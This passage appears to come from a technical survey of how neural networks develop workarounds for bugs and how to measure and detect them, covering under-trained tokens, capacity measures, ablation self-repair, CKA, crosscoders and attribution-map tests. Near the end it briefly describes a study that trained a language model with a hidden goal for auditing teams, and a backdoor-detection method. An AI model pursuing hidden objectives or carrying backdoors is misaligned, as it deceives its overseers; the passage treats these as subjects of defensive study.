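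Both indicators correlated strongly with how often each token occurred during OLMo's training, according to counts its developers supplied. This held for common tokens as well as rare ones. Land and Bartolo also ran the prompting test on nearly the whole vocabulary. It confirmed 191 tokens, 175 of which were among the 2% ranked most suspicious.

Some of these tokens resulted from errors in code. In Cohere's Command R models, strange tokens containing the English flag came from a faulty conversion step in a program for processing Wikipedia pages. The vocabulary of another model, Yi 9B, includes "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", probably because a program mishandled the line breaks before those words.

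An early version of OLMo was trained without weight decay, so the length of its input rows was not a useful indicator, and only the output indicator worked. The prompting test can also be misleading. AI21's Jamba gave a start-of-text marker a probability of only about one in 100 million, even though the marker had clearly appeared in training.

Land and Bartolo tested models whose weights they couldn't access by asking them to repeat suspicious strings. All the OpenAI models they tested from before GPT-4o failed to repeat many of these strings. They also found under-trained tokens in GPT-4o's new tokenizer.

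Unused tokens mostly waste space, but the model may also learn a small workaround for them on the output side. Land and Bartolo suggest that it learns a constant component in its final vectors that gives all unused tokens very low scores. The model wouldn't need this component if the developers removed those tokens from the vocabulary. The component takes up roughly one direction in the latent space, and the tokens' rows in the input and output matrices take up parameters. In a model with 7 billion parameters, separate input and output matrices, and vectors of 4,096 entries, 500 unused tokens would occupy 500 × 4,096 × 2 ≈ 4.1 million parameters, or about 0.06% of the total.

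## Measuring what a workaround costs

A network with spare units can use some of them for a workaround with little or no loss of performance. StyleGAN's FID on faces barely changed when the droplets disappeared, and perplexity did not change when per-head gates removed most attention sinks. The capacity a workaround uses therefore needs to be measured separately from its effect on performance.

### How much capacity a workaround occupies

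The simplest measure is a count:

share = units involved in the workaround / units in the layer.

One can count heads or parameters in the same way. This works for unused tokens, whose rows in the embedding matrices serve no other purpose, but it is misleading when a unit has several uses. Counting feature maps would include every map from 64×64 upward, because the droplet appeared in all of them, but a droplet 16 positions wide covers only about 0.02% of a 1024×1024 map. Counting heads with sinks has the same problem, since these heads still respond when a relevant token appears.

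Effective rank estimates how many dimensions of the latent space a layer uses. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the activations along the layer's principal directions, one common version is

(Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i².

A hundred directions with a variance of 1 have an effective rank of 100²/100 = 100. If a workaround adds one more direction with a variance of 10,000, the effective rank falls to 10,100² / 100,000,100 ≈ 1.02, as if the layer had lost 99 dimensions, although the original hundred directions vary as much as before. A workaround that stores an unnecessary variable in a direction with a variance of 1 would instead raise the effective rank to 101. Effective rank depends on how large the activations are, not on what the network uses them for.

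Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of a single feature, which can be a fraction of a dimension. Let W_i be the list of weights that connect feature i to the units of a layer. Its capacity is

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)².

The sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. If three features share two units, and their weight vectors have equal length and are 120° apart, each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The capacities in a layer add up to at most its number of dimensions.

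Scherlis and colleagues worked out the best way to allocate dimensions to features in a toy network that computes a weighted sum of squared features. The most important features get a whole dimension each, the least important get none, and those in between share dimensions. Sharing helps only if the features have a kurtosis above 3, which usually means that they are close to zero most of the time.

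Their formulas show how much an extra feature can increase the error on the others. With three units, six equally important features and a kurtosis of 9, each feature gets half a dimension and contributes 1.6 to the average error. If a flaw forces the network to represent a seventh feature of the same importance, each feature's share falls to 3/7 of a dimension, and each of the original six contributes 2.0, an increase of 25%. With seven units, every feature could have its own dimension, and the seventh would add no error.

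The capacity formula counts any overlap between features as interference, which is wrong when the network needs to combine those features. In the mirrored-arrow example, the hidden units calculate ReLU(s + c) and ReLU(−s − c), so the arrow s and the cue c have the same weights, (1, −1). The formula gives each a capacity of 1/2, for a total of one dimension, although the workaround needs two units. The formula also requires knowing the features in advance, which is easy in a toy network whose inputs are the features but hard in a real one.

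The last measure ignores the inside of the network and compares losses:

cost = loss with the flaw − loss without it, at equal size and equal computation.

One can also express this in parameters. If a corrected network with 80 million parameters reaches the same loss as a flawed one with 100 million, the flaw is equivalent to losing 20 million parameters, even if the workaround occupies far fewer. The comparison leaves out anything the loss doesn't measure, such as the smoothness StyleGAN gained when the droplets disappeared. It also doesn't show where in the network the capacity is lost.

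### Matched retraining

Comparing losses this way requires matched retraining, which is the strongest test of how much a workaround hurts performance because the corrected network can use the freed capacity for something else. The retraining has to meet three requirements.

The two versions should differ only in the flaw. This is simple for a labelling bug and harder for a constraint in the architecture, because removing the constraint often adds parameters. A gate on each attention head, for example, allows the head to output zero but also makes the network larger. A third version with the same number of extra parameters elsewhere would separate the two effects.

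Each version also needs several training runs, since the random starting weights and the order of the data affect the result. If the results for each version have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of s√(2/n). An 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the 5% significance level requires roughly 16(s/d)² runs of each version. That is 4 runs if d is twice s and 64 if d is half of s.

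Starting both versions from the same random weights and showing them the data in the same order can make the comparison more precise. Wang used the same data order when he compared language models with and without sink logits, but his three pairs of runs at 350 million parameters still varied so much that the 95% confidence interval for the average reduction in loss runs from about −0.026 to +0.046, which is compatible with no benefit.

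Finally, both versions should get the same number of tuning trials, and the comparison should use the best settings for each. A fix can change the size of the gradients, so a learning rate that suited the flawed network may be poor for the corrected one. Sometimes the flawed network is at a disadvantage instead, because a researcher spends weeks tuning the corrected one and runs the flawed one with its original settings.

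Even in a well-run comparison, the trace of the workaround can disappear while the score stays the same. The network may have had capacity to spare, the score may not reflect what improved, or the network may have replaced one workaround with another.

If the score improves, the fix may have helped for a different reason. Rescaling pixel values, for example, makes training easier. Training both versions until neither improves further helps separate the explanations, because a difference in training speed should shrink while a difference in what the networks can represent should remain. Another check is to apply the fix where the flaw is absent. The relaxed symmetry layers still reduced errors there, so part of their benefit had another cause.

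### How much of its resolution StyleGAN2 used

After removing the droplets, Karras and colleagues looked for wasted capacity in a different way. The original StyleGAN started with small images and added layers for higher resolutions during training. StyleGAN2 had all its layers from the start, and the researchers wanted to know whether it would still learn coarse features before fine detail.

The new generator made this easy to measure. At each resolution it produces a separate colour image, and the final picture is the sum of these images after enlargement to full size. Karras and colleagues generated 1,024 random pictures at various points in training and calculated the standard deviation σ_r of the pixel values that each resolution contributed. The share of resolution r is

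σ_r / Σ σ_r.

Low resolutions dominated at the start, as intended, and the higher ones grew in importance. The researchers expected the highest resolution, 1024×1024, to dominate by the end, but it didn't. The pictures they inspected lacked some of the pixel-level detail of real photographs and looked like sharpened 512×512 images.

A layer can contribute a small share without being short of capacity. Most of the variation in an ordinary photograph is in its large shapes, so even a perfect generator might need only a small contribution from the last layer. Contributions from different resolutions can also cancel each other out, which raises their standard deviations without changing the picture. A useful baseline would be how much variation real photographs lose when they are shrunk to 512×512 and enlarged again.

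Karras and colleagues tested their explanation by doubling the number of feature maps in the 64×64 through 1024×1024 layers of both the generator and the discriminator, which gave the generator 22% more parameters. The share of the highest resolutions rose considerably, and FID improved from 3.31 to 2.84 on faces and from 3.19 to 2.32 on cars. This supports the view that the generator had been short of capacity at high resolutions. But the droplets were already gone, so they can't have caused the shortage.

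The researchers also enlarged the original StyleGAN in the same way. These are the FID scores on faces for each step from the old design to the new one:

| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| Original | 4.40 |
| + demodulation, which removes the droplets | 4.39 |
| + regularisation applied less often | 4.38 |
| + penalty on path length | 4.34 |
| + all layers present from the start, new architectures | 3.31 |
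| + doubled feature maps (StyleGAN2) | 2.84 |
| Original with doubled feature maps | 3.98 |

The 1.14-point difference between the large networks in the last two rows can't be attributed to the old normalisation alone, because the two versions differ in four other ways. Nearly all of the improvement before the enlargement came in the step that changed the architectures, and much of that probably came from the discriminator, which never contained the droplets. In a separate comparison of networks that had all their layers from the start, FID was 4.32 with the old generator and discriminator. Changing only the discriminator improved it to 3.58, and then changing the generator improved it to 3.31.

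The small gain from demodulation is also inconclusive, because the effect of a change can depend on the rest of the network. The old discriminator may have been too weak for a better generator to make a difference. Isolating the effect of the normalisation would require putting instance normalisation back into StyleGAN2, changing nothing else, and training it several times at each of the two sizes.

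Enlarging the networks improved the old design by 0.42 and the new one by 0.47, so the gap between them hardly changed. If the old design's main problem were a workaround that took up a fixed number of units, extra units should reduce the gap. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because every figure comes from a single training run and a droplet in every feature map may take up more capacity in a larger network.

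The improvement from 3.31 to 2.84 also came with more computation. On the same machine, the smaller network trained on 61 images per second and the larger one on 31. In the time the larger network needed, the smaller one could have trained on about twice as many images.

### Why ablation gives a different answer

Ablation takes much less compute than retraining, but it can make a harmful workaround look useful. It measures how much a trained network depends on the workaround, because the later layers have adapted to it and ablation doesn't change them. For example, removing the cue from the buggy arrow network reduces it to guessing on the buggy labels. Computing the cue therefore looks indispensable, although a network trained on correct labels would do better without it.

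Ablation can greatly underestimate even how much a network depends on a component, because other parts of the network may compensate for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport someone plays. They compared two measures of an attention layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the predicted token's score (its logit) while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much that score changes when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output for a different prompt and let later layers respond.

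For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, for example, layer 20 contributed more than before. Some late feed-forward blocks that normally lower the leading token's score also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. If a component adds 1.0 to the score and the rest of the network restores 0.7, ablation makes the component look less than a third as important as it is.

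Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the original effect, so no single correction factor would recover the true effect from the measured one.

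Possibly 30% of this repair came from the final normalisation layer. This layer divides the token's vector by a scale S, and an ablation that shortens the vector lowers the scale to S′. If DE is the head's direct effect, the score then changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × change in DE.

Suppose the score is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ = 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score drops by 0.21. The 2% change of scale offsets more than half of the loss, even though no other component has changed its output.

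The usual remedy is to ablate a component together with its possible replacements. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Three heads normally contribute much of the model's preference for the right name. Removing them reduced the margin between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight known backup heads compensated. Removing all eleven had 1.9 times as much effect as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

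To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect E of ablating each remaining head u twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the main set S:

growth of u = E(u, with S removed) − E(u, with S present).

The measure ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%. The growth therefore depends on which heads are removed, so anyone measuring a workaround has to repeat the search for each set of units.

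It is less clear that the compensating parts are idle until something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they are active all along. They studied four language models that had to judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the verdict. They then varied the signal in these neurons gradually. On their scale, a dose λ of +1 is the normal signal, 0 is halfway between "true" and "false", and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. The contribution of a later component r followed a straight line,

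E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ,

for 68 of the 81 components they tested. In 52 of these the slope γ_r was negative, so the component counteracts the main signal, and its opposition weakens as the signal weakens. Ablation then looks as if it had activated a backup.

The same scale shows why setting a neuron to zero can be a poor way to remove it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 for a true statement and 4 for the matching false one, so the neutral value is 5. For the true statement, an activation of 0 is a dose of −5, far beyond the signal for "false", so the network responds to an extreme input instead of a missing one. Setting the neuron to 5 would remove the distinction without this side effect.

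Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task in these four models, and they selected components whose weights favour or suppress words about truth. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line. Their account also affects how one counts wasted capacity. If the compensating components already do something in the intact network, their capacity isn't necessarily wasted, although McGrath and colleagues remark that protection against ablation "appears to be a waste of parameters", because nobody ablates a language model in normal use.

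### Comparing the flawed and corrected networks with CKA

Matched retraining produces two networks, and a comparison of their activations may show what changed. One cannot simply compare unit 17 with unit 17, because the order of the units is arbitrary and two networks can spread the same information over their units differently. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this by comparing how each network arranges the same set of inputs. Let X and Y contain the two networks' activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, after subtracting each column's mean. Linear CKA is

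CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the root of the summed squares of a matrix's entries. The result is between 0 and 1, and rotating a network's latent space or rescaling it as a whole makes no difference. In Kornblith (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, CKA reliably matched corresponding layers of networks trained from different random weights.

The arrow example shows how poorly CKA can reflect the cost of a workaround. Suppose a layer in the corrected network contains only the arrow s, while the same layer in the buggy network contains s and, in another unit, the cue c multiplied by k. Over the four possible cases the formula reduces to

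CKA = 1/√(1 + k⁴).

This is 0.996 for k = 0.3, 0.71 for k = 1 and 0.11 for k = 3. The buggy network stores the same extra variable each time, but CKA barely falls when the activations are small and falls so far when they are large that the two networks look almost unrelated. A single massive activation can have the same effect.

Davari (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, reports that CKA is sensitive to outliers and can be changed greatly with little effect on what a network does. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding irrelevant noise can lower the CKA between otherwise identical representations, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that CKA can approach zero for two networks that compute the same function. A low value is therefore only a reason to look more closely at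 a layer, and any comparison needs a baseline. If two corrected networks trained from different random weights have a CKA of 0.85, a value of 0.84 between a flawed and a corrected network is not evidence that the flaw changed the representations.

### Crosscoders and false unique features

CKA reduces the comparison to one number, whereas a crosscoder tries to list the features that differ. It learns a dictionary of features from the activations of both networks. For each input x, an encoder calculates a strength f_j(x) for every feature j, and most of these are zero. Each network then has its own direction for each feature, which the crosscoder uses to reconstruct that network's activations:

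h_A(x) ≈ Σ_j f_j(x) d_j^A + b_A

h_B(x) ≈ Σ_j f_j(x) d_j^B + b_B

If network A is the flawed one, a feature that only A needs should have a long direction d_j^A and a direction d_j^B of length zero. In the arrow example, one would hope to find a feature that responds to mirrored pictures. The usual score is

½ (1 + (‖d_j^A‖ − ‖d_j^B‖) / max(‖d_j^A‖, ‖d_j^B‖)),

which is 1 for a feature unique to A, 0 for one unique to B, and 0.5 for one that is equally strong in both.

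Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many features with a score near 1 are not unique. The original crosscoder keeps most features at zero with an L1 penalty, which adds f_j(x)(‖d_j^A‖ + ‖d_j^B‖) to the loss for every feature. The penalty can make features falsely appear unique in two ways.

The penalty can shrink a weak direction's length to zero. Suppose a feature's direction has a true length of 1 in A and 0.4 in B, and the crosscoder picks each learned length t to minimise (a − t)² + 0.8t, where a is the true length. The best t is a − 0.4, or zero if that is negative, so the learned lengths are 0.6 and 0. The score is then 1 instead of the 0.8 that the true lengths would give.

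The crosscoder can also represent the same information differently in the two networks. For example, it might use one feature for all mirrored pictures in A, but two in B, one for mirrored pictures with text and one for those without. The penalty is the same as for a shared description, so nothing in training discourages this.

To detect such cases, Minder and colleagues take A's direction for a feature and calculate how much of it best fits B's activations. The best multiple is

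β_B = Σ f_j(x) (d_j^A · h_B(x)) / Σ f_j(x)² ‖d_j^A‖²,

where both sums run over the inputs. They calculate β_A in the same way from A's activations. The ratio β_B/β_A is close to 0 for a truly unique feature and close to 1 for a shared one. In the shrinkage example it would be 0.4, if no other feature interfered. Calculating the ratio separately for what the crosscoder reconstructs and what it misses shows which of the two problems occurred. They call this check latent scaling.

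Their other remedy, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on how many features can be active across a batch of inputs. The crosscoder keeps the features with the largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Training therefore doesn't push it to shrink the directions of the features it keeps, and discourages duplicates.

Minder and colleagues tested both versions on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and the chat model Google trained from it. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 features that seemed unique to the chat model, but most of them failed the latent scaling check. Most of the apparently unique features from BatchTopK passed. The researchers then added chat features to the original model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how close the resulting predictions came to the chat model's own. Over the first few tokens of an answer, the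 higher-scoring half of the top 3,176 BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap, and the lower-scoring half closed 6%. With the L1 version, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring half.

Comparing a flawed network with a corrected one is harder. The chat model started from the original model's weights, so most of their features were the same to begin with. Matched retraining usually starts from scratch, and two networks can then learn different features by chance. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares language models with different architectures. It designates some features as shared and gives them only 10% to 20% of the sparsity penalty on the others, so that the shared features capture what the networks have in common. Training another crosscoder on two corrected networks would show how many features unique to one network arise by chance.

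Minder and colleagues also found that the crosscoder's reconstruction errors still contained much of the difference between the two models, so a workaround could be missing from the list. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different inputs. If the corrected network detects text on clothes and the flawed one uses the same detector to recognise mirrored pictures, the crosscoder may list a unique feature even though the workaround uses hardly any new capacity.

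## When the diagnosis is wrong

A test for workarounds can raise a false alarm or miss a real workaround. False alarms are easy to raise because a network's internals are often disorderly and redundant even when the code is correct and every assumption about the data holds.

### The same picture from two different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that draw the same picture in very different ways. Each network receives the position of one pixel and outputs that pixel's colour. Running it for every pixel produces an image that shows everything the network can do. Each hidden unit's activations also form an image, so a researcher can see how the network builds the picture unit by unit.

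The first networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by picking the ones they liked from 15 at a time. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the networks behind those pictures, sometimes adding units and connections. One line of descent led to a skull, though nobody had set a target. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an equivalent one with ordinary layers. They then trained the same layers from new random weights, using gradient descent for 100,000 steps, until they produced a skull that looks identical to the original.

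In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. In the trained network, the two halves of the skull seem to have separate circuits through all 12 hidden layers, and many units show fine, irregular patterns that look nothing like a skull. Changing one weight in the evolved network can open the mouth or close one eye, while in the trained network it distorts the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internals a fractured entangled representation, meaning that pieces of one idea are scattered and unrelated ideas share units.

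The researchers checked two simpler explanations for the disorder. The first was that it came from unusual activation functions such as sine waves, which the evolved network uses, but networks trained with only ReLU were disorderly too. The second was that it might appear only when looking at single units, since a layer's information can lie along directions that combine many of them. But the trained network looked only slightly tidier when they plotted the layer's principal directions. Changing its weights in random directions still spoiled the skull, while the evolved network still gave sensible variations. The researchers chose which weight changes to print, but they published all of them. The comparison covers three pictures, a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

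*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), a theoretical paper, describes the same gap, pointing out that two representations can be equivalent on observed data and still differ when someone intervenes on them.

The trained skull network had no bug to compensate for, but someone who found separate circuits for the two halves could still suspect a bug, such as a loading error that affected one side of the picture. Matched retraining would show that this diagnosis was wrong, because a network retrained with corrected loading code would probably also have separate circuits.

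It is less clear whether large language models have the same problem. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. This suggests that GPT-3 used separate methods to add different objects, but the evidence comes only from its answers, and GPT-4 does not make the mistake.

### How much disorder to expect

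The amount of disorder depends on the architecture. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) started from networks trained by gradient descent and looked for pairs of units in the same layer with nearly the same activation pattern. They deleted one unit of each pair at random, trained the rest further, and repeated the process. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the surviving units had clearer and more symmetric patterns. Three standard pruning methods that cut to the same number of weights did not improve the patterns in this way.

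A network with no known bug can have about sixteen times as many weights as it apparently needs, so a large share of redundant units is not in itself a sign of a workaround.

Do and colleagues also added and removed layers. They scored the result by changing each non-zero weight slightly and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed a skull. The score is the share of weights for which the answer was yes. It peaked at a particular depth for each picture and fell quickly on either side. A weight with no visible effect also passes this test, so the score partly measures robustness. Still, the result is a reason to compare a suspect network only with networks of the same depth.

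*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of the human visitors. The resulting skull network was much less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but it had no neat controls for features such as the mouth.

The stage of training also matters. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on division modulo 97. It answered at least 99% of its training problems correctly within 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 steps to do as well on new problems, a delay known as grokking. The regular activation patterns behind its success on new problems emerged gradually, so a tester who examined the network early would have found irregular patterns even though there was no bug.

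Sheppard and colleagues then added a second network, an autoencoder that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations. An extra term in the loss pushed the first network toward activations that the autoencoder could reconstruct well. With this change, the median run needed about a twelfth as many steps to solve new problems. In a separate experiment with the butterfly, the same method made the activation patterns visibly more regular. Gradient descent therefore doesn't have to produce as much disorder as it usually does.

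Disorder can be harmful even where there is no bug. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this with the function y = |x|. They built one network by hand so that both sides of the function shared a circuit, and trained others by gradient descent. They then trained every network on positive inputs only, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.25 in small steps and raising it again. After 20 rounds, the hand-built network was still nearly correct on negative inputs, while the others had lost much more accuracy there. Entanglement can cause such damage. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(x + 0.5) is active for all positive inputs and some negative ones, so adjusting it for positive inputs also changes its effect on those negative ones.

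The Picbreeder networks also forgot less than trained ones when the new pictures varied something the networks already represented, such as how far the mouth was open. When the new pictures had an arbitrary X on one side of the skull, every network forgot a lot. A network that forgets easily may therefore have a disorderly representation, or its new data may not suit the representation it has, and either can happen without a bug.

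### Side effects that later layers come to depend on

Some traces begin by accident and become part of how the network works. Lehman and Stanley added spare units to every layer of the Picbreeder networks, with outgoing weights so close to zero that the pictures did not change. They then trained the networks for ten further rounds. In every task, the networks with more spare units forgot more. They conclude that training had turned the idle units into new features that did not follow the original organisation. They did not remove the units to see what depended on them.

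Removing such a trace can do harm even if it never had a purpose. Suppose a later layer has to output a quantity s with mean 0 and variance 4, and one unit supplies s plus noise with mean 0 and variance 1. If the later layer passes this on unchanged, the average squared error is 1. Now suppose two networks each add a side effect to this setup. In the first, the side effect is a constant 3 added to the unit's output, which a later bias of −3 cancels. In the second, it is another copy of s with independent noise, and the later layer averages the two copies.

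| Side effect | Error as trained | Error after ablation | Error if trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant that a bias cancels | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| A second noisy copy | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |

Ablation does more damage in the first network, where the side effect was worthless, than in the second, where it was useful. Training without the side effect distinguishes the two cases. Correcting a real flaw should lower the error or leave it unchanged, so the rise from 0.5 to 1 in the second row suggests that the trace was useful and not a harmful effect of a mistake.

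StyleGAN's droplets and the position traces in transformers may be side effects of this kind. A tester who sees only the finished network can't tell whether the trace appeared before the network began to depend on it, but copies saved earlier in training may show this. If the trace appeared long before anything depended on it, the trace probably began as a side effect.

### Workarounds that leave little to see

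A real workaround can be hard to notice when it is spread thinly across many units. In the mirrored-arrow example, the cue c is +1 for an original picture and −1 for a mirrored one. Suppose 400 units each shift by 0.1 standard deviations in the direction of c, and the rest of their variation is independent. Reading c from one unit would be right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Summing all 400 gives a shift of 40 with a standard deviation of √400 = 20, so the sum is right about 98% of the time. Someone inspecting the units one by one would find nothing, but a linear probe on the whole layer could find c almost perfectly, given enough examples.

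A linear probe can miss c even when the network stores it. Suppose the network stores c in two units that are each +1 or −1 at random, and that agree when c = +1 and disagree when c = −1. Neither unit alone is related to c. This is the XOR problem again, and a linear probe trained in the usual way ends up with both weights at zero and does no better than chance. A probe with a hidden layer would read c without error, but the controls described earlier matter more with a probe that powerful.

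Sometimes the compensation is entirely in the weights. For example, if the loading code swaps the red and blue channels of every picture, the first layer can learn the filters it would have learned anyway, with the red and blue weights exchanged. Every activation is then the same as in a correct network, so neither a probe nor CKA can find a difference. The compensation uses no extra capacity, but the network can fail if somebody later corrects the loading code and keeps the trained weights, because the channels then arrive in the opposite order from training. Checking a plain red test picture just before it enters the network reveals this bug in a minute.

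The commonest miss is probably the simplest. A programmer who doesn't suspect the mirroring code won't run a probe for mirroring.

### Do explanations reveal planted faults?

The direct way to measure how often a diagnosis fails is to plant faults and check whether the method detects them. The most thorough tests of this kind concern attribution maps, which are heatmaps that score how much each pixel contributed to the network's answer. The simplest kind of map shows, for each pixel, how much a slight change in that pixel would change the answer.

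Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tried 15 attribution methods on four faults:

1. The training data contained a misleading cue. Every bird had a sky behind it and every dog a bamboo forest.
2. One in ten training pictures had the wrong label.
3. Random values replaced some of a trained network's weights, starting from the last layer.
4. The network received pictures of a kind it had not trained on.

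The maps did best on the first fault. The network classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the cue. The researchers checked whether the maps showed this by comparing them with masks of what an ideal map would highlight, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. When they weighted the mask by how the network responded to the background alone, the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. With an unweighted mask of the background, most scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two scored below 0.08. One of those two had scored 0.98 on the weighted mask, so a high score here depends heavily on which mask the tester chooses.

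The wrong labels were much harder to find. The researchers made two maps for the same training picture, one from a network trained with the correct label for that picture and one from a network trained with the wrong label. The similarity between the two maps was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method.

For the third fault, several methods gave nearly the same map before and after the top layers lost their learned weights. These methods change the rules for running the calculation backwards through the network, which makes the map almost independent of the top layers' weights. They would therefore miss a workaround in those layers.

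The fourth fault showed how a map can mislead the eye. The researchers took pictures of clothing and compared maps from a network trained on clothing with maps from one trained on handwritten digits. For the simplest gradient method, the maps looked alike, with a similarity score of 0.70, but their rankings of the pixels were essentially unrelated, with a correlation of 0.001.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a program that recognises dog breeds. The participants saw pictures, the program's answers and the maps, then rated whether they would recommend it for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings for the three methods in the study:

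| Program | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the program trained with wrong labels mostly because its answers were wrong, and the maps played little part. They were less certain about the program that relied on the background, and some recommended it. A network with a successful workaround is more like the second program, since its answers look right and only its internals could reveal the workaround. The researchers caution that most people can check a dog's breed for themselves, and that users might rely more on the maps in a field they don't know.

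Testers in the first study knew what the misleading cue was. *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, a 2022 follow-up by some of the same researchers, examined whether explanations reveal a misleading cue when the user doesn't know what it is. The methods tested were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Attribution maps also sometimes pointed to a cue that the network did not use.

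Explanations can work better on other faults. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes an experiment in which online participants looked for a fault involving missing values in the data. Those who saw explanations from SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features, or from a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, consistently did better than those who saw only predictions. Participants who saw explanations from LIME, another method, did not do as well. Success with missing values is therefore little evidence that the same kind of tool would help people find mirrored pictures.

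All of these faults are in the data or were introduced after training, and none is a coding mistake that the network learned to compensate for. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes an experimental design that would suit such mistakes. Researchers contaminate the training data, count how many of the contaminated examples an explanation helps to find, correct those examples, and measure how much the network improves. The same procedure, using unswapped labels instead of random wrong ones, would test whether a method can find a workaround and whether finding it is useful.

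In a more recent test, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to discover what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. Their tools included sparse autoencoders, which list the features in one network much as a crosscoder does for two. But these teams could also search the training data, and the team that failed had access to neither the data nor the model's weights, so the result doesn't show how much the sparse autoencoders contributed. The hidden goal also affected the model's behaviour, whereas a good workaround may not.

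### Finding faults nobody suspected

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching the examiner's body language. Researchers use his name for networks that rely on a shortcut and so give right answers for the wrong reason.

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, look for such shortcuts without naming them first. They point out that methods for measuring a network's response to a concept work only for concepts somebody has already chosen. Attribution maps don't require choosing a concept, but nobody can look through a million of them. They therefore extend Spectral Relevance Analysis, an earlier method that makes a map for every picture in a class and sorts the maps into clusters, so that a person needs to look only at the clusters. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues used the earlier method to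 discover that an image classifier recognised horses partly by a source tag in the corner of the photographs.

This could work on the network with the unswapped labels. If the network detected mirrored pictures by the writing on clothes, the maps for those pictures might form a cluster that highlights text, which has no obvious connection with the direction a car faces. But a person would still have to find the cluster suspicious, and the cue must be in a particular part of the picture, because a trace left by camera processing across the whole image would not stand out on a map.

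Anders and colleagues describe two ways to make a network rely less on a known shortcut. In the first, they collect pictures with and without the shortcut, train a linear classifier to tell them apart from a layer's activations, and suppress the direction it finds. In the second, they add the shortcut to pictures of every class and continue training, so that it no longer helps to predict the label. They report that both methods worked, in data that included photographs of skin lesions. Neither would be the right remedy for a workaround, because the flaw it works around would remain.

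Anders and colleagues also tried a method that works directly on activations. Tran and colleagues had developed it to find backdoors, which an attacker creates by adding a small pattern to training pictures and giving them all the same false label. For each class, the method finds the direction v along which the activations vary most, and scores every picture by

τ_i = ((a_i − â) · v)²,

where a_i is the picture's activation vector and â is the class average. High scores mark outliers.

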